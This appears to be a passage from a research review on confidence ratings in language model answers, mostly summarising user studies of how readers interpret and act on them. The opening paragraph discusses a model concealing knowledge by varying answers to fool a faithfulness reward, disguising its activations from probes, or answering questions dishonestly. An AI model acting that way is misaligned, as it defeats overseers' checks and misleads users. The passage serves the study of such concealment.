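Detecting concealment requires other evidence. RLMF's faithfulness reward would catch a model that gives the same answer in every sample but gives it a confidence of 0.7, though not one that deliberately varied its answers to match that confidence. Probes on the model's activations might reveal knowledge that the model conceals in its text, unless training also teaches it to disguise those activations. Asking the model directly about the items on a reference list can expose facts that it left out of the biography it wrote, but only if it answers honestly.

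### What readers do with the numbers

Even honest confidence is useful only if it changes what readers believe or check. The largest relevant experiment, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), showed 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer each, about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer came with a confidence label or percentage for the whole answer, with sources, or with neither. Which of these people saw had a very small effect on their trust, and the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. People trusted answers with percentages least. The experiment paired high and low confidence with both right and wrong answers, so it measures how people react to what they are shown, but can't show whether accurate confidence ratings would help them.

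Their interviews with eight people suggest that the effects were weak partly because people interpreted the confidence scores differently. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others read it as the share of the answer that was right or that came from its source. One person thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer. Another used it to decide "how much research I should put in myself", which is closer to what a developer would want.

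A few studies have highlighted the parts of an answer that may be wrong. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people compared products using AI search answers, and some saw colored highlights on figures that were likely to be wrong. The highlights helped them notice wrong figures and make better decisions, while their ratings of the tool's reliability changed little. This is the most encouraging result, but it covers a few product measurements rather than dozens of claims in prose. Warren and colleagues also cite a study in which highlighting uncertain passages made people rely less on wrong answers but reject correct ones more often.

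Other results give reason for caution. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links each claim in an answer about research papers to its evidence. The 26 participants trusted the language model less when they used the interface, but how much they relied on the model's answers did not change significantly. *RELIC* (2023) is a tool that marks confidence within the text. In an early study for it, no participant judged a passage reliable from the model's word probabilities alone, so the designers linked each score to supporting and conflicting samples.

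People also differ in how they use a confidence score. In the user study for *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), one participant became very skeptical when the model's confidence was below 50%, while another relied on the model whatever its confidence when they had no idea of the answer themselves. Participants in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) gained more confidence in their own decisions when they had relied on a model too much or too little than when they had relied on it appropriately.

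None of these studies gave readers a long answer with a trained confidence on every claim and counted the errors they caught. A direct test could show readers the same biography with three sets of confidence numbers: the model's own, the same numbers shuffled among the claims, and their average on every claim. Researchers would count how many false claims readers caught and how many true ones they rejected. If readers did no better with the model's own numbers than with the average, the model's higher AUROC would not yet be helping them.
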